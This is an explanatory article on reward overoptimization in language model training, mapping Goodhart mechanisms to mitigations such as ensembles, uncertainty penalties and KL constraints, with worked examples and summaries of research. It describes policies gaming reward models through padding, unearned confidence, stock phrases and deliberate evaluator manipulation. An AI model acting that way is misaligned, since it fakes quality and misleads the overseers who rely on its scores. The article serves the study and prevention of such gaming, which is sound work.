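# Matching Mitigations for Reward Overoptimization to the Goodhart Mechanisms They Address

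## How optimizing an imperfect reward goes wrong

Reward overoptimization can occur when an AI system learns from a score that only approximates what its designers want. Designers use such scores because what they want, such as correct and useful answers, is usually hard to measure. At first, the score and quality rise together. With enough optimization, the score keeps rising while quality falls or stops improving. This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control.

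For a language model, optimization is a loop. The model, called the policy, receives a prompt and samples a response. A scorer gives the response a number, called the proxy reward, and an optimizer makes high-scoring responses more common. The loop doesn't use the true reward, which is what the designers want, because measuring it could require an expert to review every sample.

The scoring device is often a reward model, a network trained on comparisons or ratings to predict which responses people prefer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, in which people pick the better of two responses and the network learns scores whose difference predicts the pick. Another language model can judge in place of people. For mathematics and code, developers often use a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects a response, such as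 an answer checker or a test suite. Training against a verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's weights over many rounds of sampling and scoring. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the weights. In both cases, the result is compared with the reference policy, which is the model before reward optimization. Reinforcement learning commonly penalizes KL divergence from the reference policy. To compute this divergence, take the log of the ratio of each response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy, then average over the new policy's responses.

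A toy case in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a policy with three possible responses to one prompt. A good response (true reward 0.9) and a mediocre one (0.6) each come up 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4) comes up 2% of the time. The proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the two common responses correctly and overrates the rare one. Simple arithmetic extends the case to best-of-N:

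| Samples drawn (N) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four samples, the good response is usually among them and is selected. With a hundred, the pool includes the bad response 87% of the time, and the bad response is selected whenever it is present.

Checking a real system for overoptimization would take a great many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. They treated its score, the "gold reward", as the true reward and used smaller reward models trained on its labels as proxies. The gold reward rose and then fell under both reinforcement learning and best-of-N. Overoptimization can also occur without a fall in the true reward. In *Better Call Reward* (2026),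 a study of legal reasoning models, a proxy built from surface features rose from -0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

### Four mechanisms and their first remedies

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can diverge from its goal. The paper grew out of Garrabrant's earlier forum post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which also proposed a remedy for each.

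Estimation noise, in their terms regressional Goodhart, is random error in the proxy. If the proxy equals the true reward plus noise, a response with a very high score probably has a high true reward and probably also a lucky error, so selection picks out both. When the true reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show, each extra point of proxy reward brings an expected gain in true reward of

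Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise)).

With equal variances, half of an apparent gain is real. The true reward still goes up, which is why Garrabrant called this mechanism the most benign of the four, though also the hardest to avoid. He advised taking the highest-scoring option anyway, looking for a proxy that tracks the goal more closely, and using a second proxy with independent errors to get an unbiased estimate of the result. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, recommends a Bayes estimate, which pulls extreme scores back towards typical values, but warns that the estimate is only as good as its assumptions. Whether the mechanism is benign also depends on the shape of the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that when the gap between proxy and goal has a long-tailed distribution, optimizing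 the proxy can harm the goal.

Extrapolation error (extremal Goodhart) appears where responses are unlike those on which the proxy was fitted. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes. A simplified model may fit well over the observed range and badly beyond it, as a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve. The relationship between the proxy and the goal may also change past some threshold, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Garrabrant proposed stopping short of the extreme, through regularization or quantilization. A quantilizer draws at random from the top fraction *f* of a distribution that the designers trust. If the proxy's average error under that distribution is at most *c*, the expected overestimate is at most *c*/*f*. An average error of 0.02 therefore allows an expected overestimate of up to 0.2 when drawing from the top 10%, and up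 to 2 when drawing from the top 1%. *Embedded Agency* points out that the scheme doesn't provide the trusted distribution or the value of *c*, so somebody has to supply them.

A misleading feature (causal Goodhart) correlates with quality in the data but does not cause it. Garrabrant's example is a person who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to grow taller. He suggested either choosing among existing options by their proxy values, rather than acting to raise the proxy, or working out the causal structure first. Best-of-N resembles choosing among existing options, whereas reinforcement learning changes the process that writes the responses. Manheim and Garrabrant note that even under pure selection, a mistaken causal picture can make noise and extrapolation error worse.

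Adversarial Goodhart, in the 2018 definition, occurs when an agent with different goals causes the collapse. The usual example is the possibly legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Garrabrant suggested only two mitigations. The first was to keep the measure secret, which he did not expect to work against a much more intelligent adversary. The second was to choose a proxy so simple, and optimize it so hard, that adversaries have no room to interfere, though he said this was not a good plan.

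The taxonomy predates its use on language models, and Garrabrant wrote that he could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues supplied one in 2022, answer length, which they also used to illustrate extremal Goodhart. Usage has since drifted from the 2018 definitions. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the labels to coding agents, and its regressional example is an agent that writes fast but unmaintainable code when pushed hard for speed. Under the 2018 definitions, that looks more like extrapolation error, since nothing in it is random. Wang and colleagues instead sort failures by what the policy exploits: surface features, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator, or the surrounding software. Their scheme helps locate a failure, but the older taxonomy is more useful for choosing a fix because it explains why the score was wrong.

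Manheim and Garrabrant note that their varieties of Goodhart's law often occur together. *Embedded Agency* gives the rough order in which they appear as optimization grows stronger (regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial) and warns against mistaking a solution to some of them for a solution to all.

### Two senses of "adversarial"

The cobra breeders had their own goal and understood how the bounty worked. A language model could play the same role if it internally modelled its evaluator, predicted what would pass, and wrote accordingly. Gao and colleagues set this case aside because they judged their models too weak for it, but newer models may be capable of it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) probed models for signs that they could predict what a flawed evaluator of code would accept. In the paper's environment, visible hacking appeared only once a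 model also showed a measurable signal that it could make such predictions.

The same damage can occur, however, without an agent that has goals or a model of the reward model. Best-of-N only picks the highest-scoring of N responses. If one response in a thousand contains a string of words that the proxy overrates, best-of-N will select it when N is large enough. Reinforcement learning will also make the policy repeat the string, because it is rewarded each time it appears. *Embedded Agency* connects the cases with and without such an agent by observing that a rich enough search space is bound to contain some adversarial strategies, so the search itself can produce an adversary.

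From here on, "exploitation" means search that finds and repeats responses because the proxy wrongly scores them high, whether or not anything in the system intends it. An "exploit" is a response, or kind of response, with high proxy reward and low true reward. We will use "deliberate manipulation" for the special case in which a policy models its evaluator and manipulates it on purpose.

The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objected that "adversarial" refers to agents while the other categories have statistical definitions, which makes it hard to show that the categories exclude one another. Defining "adversarial" without requiring an agent removes this inconsistency, because all four categories then describe errors and how search acts on them. But it also increases the overlap between categories, because search can exploit any error. The label is most useful for narrow,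 specific errors that seldom affect ordinary responses and become important only because the optimizer reaches them.

The same post argued that regressional Goodhart is not Goodhart's law, because a noisy measure can remain just as informative at the top of its range. The argument has some merit. With well-behaved noise and no other fault, the true reward keeps rising, though by less than the designers expected, so overoptimization in the strict sense never happens.

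### A running example

Suppose a company trains an assistant to answer factual questions. It has raters compare pairs of answers, trains a reward model on their choices, and then uses reinforcement learning to optimize the assistant against the reward model. The reward model has four faults.

Raters sometimes click the wrong answer or disagree on close calls, so the scores contain random error, called estimation noise. A new batch of ratings would have produced different errors.

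Nearly all the answers in the training pairs were under 150 words, and in that range longer answers were better because they left less out. The reward model makes an extrapolation error when it extends this trend to 900-word answers, where the additional length is padding.

Confident answers also won more often. Their writers tended to know the subject, which made the answers both confident and correct. Rewarding the tone alone teaches the assistant to sound sure even when it is wrong. Confidence is a misleading feature, and more ratings of the same kind would only confirm the correlation.

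The last example is exploitation. A handful of excellent training answers happened to end with the phrase "Hope that settles it", so the reward model now adds a large bonus to any answer containing it, right or wrong. The assistant almost never wrote the phrase before reinforcement learning, but once a sample includes it, reinforcement learning spreads it to every answer.

Wang and colleagues list verbosity and an authoritative tone among the habits that policies pick up from reward models. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a judge that matches the true reward on typical outputs but overrates a few rare ones, and the stock phrase fits this pattern. In the paper's simplified model, the judge's mean squared error on ordinary samples equals the probability of a bad output times the square of the overrating. If one answer in a thousand is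 bad and the judge overrates it by 2 points, the error is 0.004, which would be hard to detect with a validation set of ordinary answers.

The assignments hold because the example specifies where each error came from. In a real reward model, the mechanisms are harder to separate. If the longer answers had won only because informed writers write more, length would be a misleading feature even below 150 words. This is the other reading Gao and colleagues give it. Confidence pushed far beyond anything in the ratings also becomes an extrapolation error. A single confident-sounding 900-word answer that ends in the stock phrase gets its score from several errors at once.

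### The matching as a working hypothesis

It is tempting to give each fault its own countermeasure:

| Fault in the example | Mechanism | Proposed countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors in the ratings | Estimation noise | Uncertainty penalty |
| Length bonus learned on short answers | Extrapolation error | Distributional constraint |
| Bonus for confident tone | Misleading feature | None among these three |
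| Bonus for the stock phrase | Exploitation | Adversarial training |

An uncertainty penalty subtracts more from a response's estimated reward the more uncertain the estimate is. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, call this pessimism a natural answer to errors in the reward model. A distributional constraint, such as a KL penalty, keeps the policy close to the kinds of responses on which the proxy was reliable. This fits Garrabrant's general advice to use regularization against extrapolation error. Adversarial training searches for exploits and corrects the reward on those it finds. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a related method that turns signs of emerging exploitation into a training signal.

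The pairing is a working hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt every row. Garrabrant's own remedy for noise included no penalty, which makes sense because if all responses are equally uncertain, the penalty subtracts the same amount from each and doesn't change their ranking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that constraining distance from the original behaviour helps when that distance is informative about the evaluator's error, but cannot replace identifying the error. When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, even a small KL limit can let the proxy reward grow without bound, according to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026). Adversarial training can correct only the exploits that its search finds. The scheme has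 no mitigation for the confident tone.

If the mitigations are matched to the right mechanisms, a KL penalty should shorten the assistant's 900-word answers but leave its unearned confidence roughly unchanged. Training against the stock phrase should not reduce the padding.

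## Telling the mechanisms apart in a training run

During a real training run, a team sees only a rising proxy reward and, if it runs them, occasional independent checks of quality. How the two measures diverge gives the first clue to which mechanism is responsible.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues measured the two curves using proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Their gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to train the proxies, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, or best-of-N with N up to 60,000.

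They expressed the gold reward as a function of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. KL is measured here in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. For best-of-N it depends only on N:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Two curves fitted the gold reward R, counted from the reference policy's level:

- Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α governs the early rise and β governs the later decline. The team chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and that curve then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so it probably fails for very small *d*.

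For best-of-N with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks where α − 2βd = 0. This gives d = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of d² = 6.25 nats and an N of about 1,400.

| N | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the gain occurs by N = 100. The fall between N = 1,400 and N = 60,000 is only 7%, which could easily go undetected with a small evaluation set.

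The coefficients do not carry over from one method to the other. In the reinforcement learning formula, α = 1 and β = 0.2 would put the peak at d = 55, or about 3,000 nats. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare methods. The two methods looked more alike in plots of gold reward against proxy reward.

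### What noise alone predicts

Suppose the proxy's only fault is estimation noise, so it equals X + Z, where X is the gold reward, Z is noise independent of X, and both are normally distributed. Best-of-N selects on this sum alone. Because X and the sum are jointly normal, the expected value of X rises linearly with the sum, and the slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the sum. The covariance is Var(X), because Z is independent of X, and the variance of the sum is Var(X) + Var(Z). The slope is therefore Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)), the ratio stated earlier.

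With variances of 1 and 0.5, the slope is 2/3, so a proxy gain of 3 yields a gold gain of 2. The slope is the same at every proxy level and cannot be negative, so a falling gold curve points to another mechanism or to noise that violates the assumptions.

Heavy-tailed errors can break them, because a very high score then usually belongs to an ordinary response with one enormous error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top proxy scores. A simulation in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) added independent errors from different distributions to a true reward and applied best-of-N sampling with N up to 65,536. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, the true reward never rose significantly above zero.

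If the error is independent of the true reward, best-of-N is at least as likely to select a better response as a worse one, so it cannot push the average true reward below the reference policy's. A best-of-N result worse than the reference policy therefore needs another explanation.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the proxy's error is independent of the true reward. If the true reward has variance *a*, the error has variance *b* and their covariance is *c*, the slope of true reward against proxy reward in the Gaussian case is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). The slope is positive as long as the true reward varies more than the error, but otherwise it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, true reward falls by a quarter of a point on average for each extra point of proxy reward. Such a proxy systematically overrates bad responses,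 so its error is hardly noise in the ordinary sense.

The noise-only model also ties the slope to the reward model's accuracy. At a slope of 2/3, the proxy and the gold model should rank about 80% of response pairs the same way. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of prediction in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on preference data, each with a different share of the labels flipped, and used each model in turn as the gold model for the others. Under best-of-N, some proxy-gold pairs fell well off the predicted line. Gold scores hardly dropped under optimization when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but they declined for nearly all proxies when 15% of its labels were flipped, even at similar accuracy. They suggest that other Goodhart effects occurred in the second case. If so, random label mistakes do not always produce harmless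 noise in the scores, perhaps because a trained network turns them into fixed errors that search can find.

Gao and colleagues used the noise-only case to interpret their coefficients. Proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to *d*, so they attributed the difference between its slope and α to noise. They expected misleading features to look much like noise. They attributed β mostly to extrapolation error and took its decline in larger reward models as a sign that those models were more robust.

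This is an interpretation, and no experiment in the paper separates the mechanisms. The team varied the reward model's size and the amount of data, and either change could affect every kind of error. The labels always agreed with the gold model, so there were no rater mistakes to vary. A large β means the gold reward declines quickly, but it doesn't show which mechanism caused the decline.

### Five tests and what to expect from them

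The shape of a curve is not enough to identify the mechanism. The table applies five tests to the assistant that answers factual questions and gives the likely results for each of its faults occurring alone.

| Test | Random rating errors | Length bonus | Confident tone | Stock phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | True reward rises more slowly than proxy | True reward rises, then falls | True reward lags or stalls | Proxy jumps, true reward does not |
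| Disagreement between reward models | Present on all answers | Grows with length | Small | Depends on which models saw the phrase in training |
| Likelihood under the reference policy | Ordinary | Low | Ordinary | Low at the phrase only |
| Editing one feature | No consistent effect | Padding raises the score | Confident wording raises the score | Adding the phrase raises the score |
| Targeted search | Unrelated mistakes | Very long answers | Confident wrong answers | The same phrase again and again |

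Each test can also mislead.

### Proxy against an independent judge

This test scores the same outputs twice at regular intervals, once with the proxy and once with a judge not used in training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the second judge is a stronger model from a different family, and both judges grade the policy every 20 training steps on prompts unlike the training prompts. The signal is a gap between their scores that widens during training. The size of the gap is not used as evidence because one judge may be more lenient, but a constant difference in leniency cannot make the gap widen.

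Noise alone can also make proxy and true reward diverge. If true reward rises by 2/3 of a point for every point of proxy reward, the gap widens by a third of a point each time. A true reward that stalls or falls is a stronger sign of a mechanism other than noise. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a clear case, in which a reward for format alone rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. In *Better Call Reward*, the true reward stayed flat and the policy also pushed its surface features to the limit set by the token budget, which suggests that it was exploiting length.

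A falling correlation between proxy and true reward is weaker evidence. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that even with normal noise, the correlation among responses above a score threshold shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, while the true reward keeps improving. An alarm based on correlation could therefore go off in a healthy run.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed use of an independent judge. The researchers trained models on medical and science questions, with a language model as the training judge. It checked each answer against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria specific to the prompt, one criterion at a time. A panel of three stronger models from different companies checked the same criteria but supplied no reward. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited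 by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science with a weak training judge, but stayed between 15% and 28% with a strong one, with no upward trend.

A rising share of false credits could partly reflect noise, because random errors make up more of the new credits once real improvements run out. But the quality of the medical model trained with the weak judge also fell. Mahmoud and colleagues found that its score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

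The test is misleading when the judge has the same faults as the proxy. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, so it could not detect what the rubrics left out. In the medical run with the strong training judge, the panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% without it. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less correct and much less concise, so completeness had become a misleading feature in the terms used here.

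Gold reward models make mistakes too. Gao and colleagues show the answers best-of-N chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At N = 10 it chose the correct answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. At N = 30,000 it chose an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55. Scores on individual prompts are also erratic, so the test needs averages over many prompts.

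Panels are also expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that requires no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sample answers, and compare the probabilities the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write as if it had seen the rubric. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak, while the training judge's reward kept rising almost to the end. But the signal does not detect omissions from the rubric. It kept improving to the end of the medical run in which rubric-free judges preferred the original policy.

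### Disagreement between reward models

When several reward models score the same responses, the spread of their scores indicates how much the reward depends on chance differences in their training. A spread that is already large on the reference policy's responses suggests estimation noise. If the spread grows as the policy changes, that suggests extrapolation error, because models that score familiar responses similarly may extrapolate differently.

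We can also use disagreement between reward models to estimate the slope in the noise-only formula. If two reward models have independent errors of equal size, the correlation between their scores equals that slope. Suppose the correlation is 0.67, and an independent judge on the same scale finds a gold gain of 0.5 for a proxy gain of 3. Noise alone would reduce the gold gain from 3 to about 2, so something else must cause the remaining shortfall of about 1.5.

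This calculation counts any error the models share as quality. Models trained on the same ratings with different random seeds share the raters' mistakes, so their disagreement understates the noise. Separately collected ratings give a better estimate, though agreement still doesn't show that the reward is right.

### Likelihood under the reference policy

The team takes the responses with the highest proxy reward and computes how probable each was under the reference policy. If the proxy's errors are concentrated in improbable responses, extrapolation error is the likely cause. If errors are just as common among probable ones, noise or a misleading feature is more plausible.

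Probability matters only as a proxy for whether the reward model was trained on similar responses. A valid proof may be improbable and still get the right score. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that raise KL without affecting either reward, and that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. Wang and colleagues give the example of a flattering tone, which a policy can adopt with little effect on total KL.

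Averages can also hide a local change. If the assistant used to write "Hope that settles it" in one of every thousand answers and now writes it in all of them, that adds about 6.9 nats to each answer's log ratio. Averaged over 300 tokens, this is 0.02 nats per token, which would be hard to notice. Plotting the log ratio token by token would make the phrase stand out.

Internal activations may give a finer measure of unfamiliarity. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) compares a policy's hidden states on eight overoptimized responses and eight normal ones, and finds clear differences. With so few responses, the comparison illustrates the idea but doesn't validate a detector.

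### Editing one feature while holding content fixed

The reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. One can check for this fault directly by adding an apology to a set of answers, changing nothing else, and scoring them again. If the proxy reward rises on average but quality doesn't, the reward depends on the apology itself.

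Wang and colleagues describe a version called an evaluator stress test, which compares the effects of changing the format and damaging the content. A proxy whose score changes more in response to the format change is scoring surface features. *EST-PRM* (2026) extends the idea to reward models that grade each step of a solution, varying the structure of the reasoning while keeping the correctness of the final answer fixed.

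It is hard to edit one feature of an answer without changing others, since shortening it may remove facts and softening its tone may change what it claims. A positive result can also fail to identify the mechanism, as with the two readings of the length bonus. To test which reading is right, the team could ask the reference policy for somewhat longer answers within the original 150-word range and have experts check them. If the longer answers are better, length does contribute to quality in that range, and the fault is extrapolation beyond it.

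*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows that three outcomes can produce the same scores on a fixed set of test answers: a successful correction, a bias that has moved to another feature, and an overcorrection that lowers the true reward. In its language model example, a length penalty shortened responses but also shifted confidence and accuracy, which stayed at their original levels without the penalty. The paper proves that evaluators can separate the three outcomes by testing the policy's own outputs and tracking features other than the one they corrected.

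### Targeted search for bad responses with high scores

The last test looks for exploits directly. Researchers can run best-of-N with a much larger N than the product will use, train a second policy to find high-scoring outputs, or insert suspicious phrases by hand. People or a trusted checker then audit the top results. If many failures share a specific trick, that suggests exploitation, since noise should produce unrelated mistakes.

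Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such patterns in 53,447 criteria that the training judges had wrongly credited. They had a language model explain each error and then grouped the explanations. In 36% of cases, the judge had credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, it had credited something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29% it had matched the topic too loosely. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors, but the proportions barely changed between judges or during training, so the policies were exploiting the same kinds of weakness more rather than finding new ones.

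Failing to find an exploit is weak evidence of safety. If auditors check 3,000 random responses and find no exploits, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, best-of-1,000 sampling would have a 63% chance of drawing at least one exploit. A search for exploits can also overstate the risk by finding strings that the policy would never produce in training.

### Evidence that the tests work

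The largest test of automatic detectors covered here comes from classical reinforcement learning, with games, simulated robots and navigation tasks. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) checked six detectors against expert labels on 2,156 episodes. The combined system found 81.7% of the hacking episodes, and 78.4% of its alarms were correct. A larger share of its alarms would be false where hacking is rarer. Two of the detectors compare the proxy with the true reward, which a team training a language model usually doesn't have. The paper also sorts failures by type of behaviour, so its accuracy figures do not show whether a detector can identify a Goodhart mechanism.

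A controlled experiment can do more because the experimenter knows the cause. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that adds known biases to the judge, trains a policy against that judge, and provides an automated system for detecting the resulting hacks. The testbed suits tests for misleading features and exploitation. Wang and colleagues warn that a fixed set of known hacks would encourage detectors that miss new ones, and recommend training models to invent new exploits. Neither approach covers noise or extrapolation error, so experimenters would also have to plant random rating errors in some runs and gaps in the reward model's training data in others, then see whether the five tests can tell the mechanisms apart.

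## Ensembles and uncertainty penalties against estimation noise

The working hypothesis is that an uncertainty penalty is the right mitigation for random rating errors. To apply one, a team needs to know how uncertain each score is, but a standard reward model outputs only the score. Teams therefore usually train an ensemble of several reward models and combine their scores. Averaging the scores reliably reduces noise. A team can also mark down responses whose scores vary widely across the models, but this does not reliably reduce noise.

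### How an ensemble scores a response

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, built and used their ensembles in four steps:

1. They made five copies of one pretrained language model and gave each a new output layer that produces a score.
2. They trained every copy on the same comparisons but with a different random seed, which changed the output layer's starting values and the order of the data.
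3. During optimization, all five copies scored each response that the policy sampled.
4. A fixed rule turned the five scores into one number, which the optimizer treated as the reward.

They compared three rules for the last step:

- **Mean:** the average of the members' scores.
- **Minimum:** the lowest score that any member gives.
- **Variance penalty:** the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

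Suppose three ensemble members score two responses. Response A gets 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and response B gets 0.6, 2.6 and 4.6. The variance is 0.007 for A and 2.67 for B.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.6 | B |
| Minimum | 1.9 | 0.6 | A |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.27 | A |

A has a higher penalized score than B once λ exceeds about 0.23. That threshold depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every score doubles the means but quadruples the variances. A λ of 0.5 can therefore be mild for one reward model and severe for another. The variance formula also matters in small ensembles. Hahami and colleagues divide by one less than the number of members, which would raise B's variance to 4 and lower its penalized score to 0.6.

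### What averaging does and what the penalty does

If the ensemble members' errors are independent, averaging *k* scores divides the error variance by *k*. In the earlier noise-only example, five members would cut the noise variance from 0.5 to 0.1 and raise the slope of true reward against proxy reward from 0.67 to 0.91. But members trained on the same ratings share some errors, which averaging can't remove. If half of the noise variance were common to all five, the slope would rise only to 0.77.

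When noise is equally large on every response, an uncertainty penalty doesn't change their ranking, and taking the ensemble's minimum is worse than taking its mean. With five members and independent, normally distributed errors, the minimum has about 45% of a single member's error variance, while the mean has 20%.

A penalty becomes useful when some scores are noisier than others, because a high score is more likely to be due to luck if it is uncertain. The Bayes estimate that *Embedded Agency* recommends shows roughly how large the correction should be. Suppose the true reward has mean 0 and variance 1 across responses. The error variance estimated from B's scores is about 4 per ensemble member, or 1.33 for the mean of three. The Bayes estimate multiplies B's mean by 1/(1 + 1.33), giving 1.1, and leaves A at almost 2.0, so it ranks A above B, as the penalized score does.

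When an uncertain score is below average, the Bayes estimate raises it, because noise probably made it too low, while the variance penalty lowers it further. This difference hardly matters for best-of-N, which uses only the top score. Reinforcement learning also uses low scores to decide which responses to make less likely, so a variance penalty will discourage uncertain responses more than the evidence warrants.

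### One formula for the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from a contest with an imaginary adversary. They replace a response's single score with a probability distribution *p* over the rewards it might deserve. The adversary may swap *p* for another distribution *Q* to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays a cost of β times the KL divergence of *Q* from *p*. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

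min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) }

The adversary does best by shifting probability towards low rewards in proportion to exp(−r/β):

Q(r) = p(r) exp(−r/β) / C, where C = E_p[exp(−r/β)]

The log of Q/p is then −r/β − log C. Averaging this over Q gives the KL divergence, −E_Q[r]/β − log C. Multiplying by β and adding E_Q[r] cancels the reward terms and leaves −β log C, so

effective reward = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

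For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). The effective reward is therefore μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). When β is very large, the penalty on tilting keeps the adversary from changing the distribution, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, that penalty vanishes and the formula gives the minimum.

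For response B with β = 1, the adversary puts 87% of the probability on the lowest score, 0.6. The expected reward falls to 0.90 and the KL cost is 0.66, for a total of 1.56. The variance penalty gives 1.27 because it approximates the three scattered scores with a normal distribution. With β = 0.25, the exact formula gives 0.87, while the variance penalty gives −2.73, far below any member's score.

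The paper reports no training experiments, so it gives no evidence on whether the exact formula improves a policy. Its advice on choosing λ also looks doubtful. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting the adversary's β equal to the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty, which would leave no free λ to tune, though they acknowledge that the two coefficients play different roles. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which this rule gives λ = 50, but they used λ = 0.1 in a reinforcement learning run. At λ = 50, response B would score about −131, whereas the exact formula would give 0.61, nearly the same as taking the minimum. Hahami and colleagues say such gaps in λ may arise because a freely chosen λ compensates for badly calibrated variances.

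Probability theory by itself doesn't require pessimism either. The same paper derives a second formula, from a Bayesian treatment without an adversary, in which uncertainty raises the effective reward. The argument for subtracting uncertainty instead is that an optimizer searches for overrated responses, so overestimates do more damage than underestimates.

### Experiments with planted rating errors

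Coste and colleagues used the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues, but in one condition they also flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and compared pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models in the main experiments had 44 million.

The best-of-N experiments went up to N = 12,500. With correct labels, all three rules (mean, minimum and variance penalty) had a final gold score about 30% above the average for single reward models. With flipped labels, the improvement reached 75%. The zero point of a reward scale is usually arbitrary, so the ordering is more informative than the percentages. Neither the minimum nor the variance penalty showed any overoptimization in either condition, but the mean did when labels were flipped.

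Well-behaved noise alone can't produce such a decline, so the mean's failure fits Wen and colleagues' suggestion that trained networks turn some label mistakes into fixed errors. If only one member has learned such an error, the mean still includes part of the undeserved reward. The minimum includes none of it as long as at least one member scores the response correctly.

The reinforcement learning runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that updates the policy in small steps. Over 3,000 steps without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, 20 times as large, which significantly reduced gold reward.

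The gains persisted with reward models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and a fifth member added little. In all these runs, the team collected its labels before optimization and never updated the reward models, so the results don't cover training that gathers new ratings during optimization.

More recent results are less favourable. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) tested the variance penalty with three smaller reward models whose total size was comparable to that of one full reward model. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a gold model preferred the policy's response to a human-written one. TL;DR is a summarization task, and AlpacaFarm is a benchmark of general instructions.

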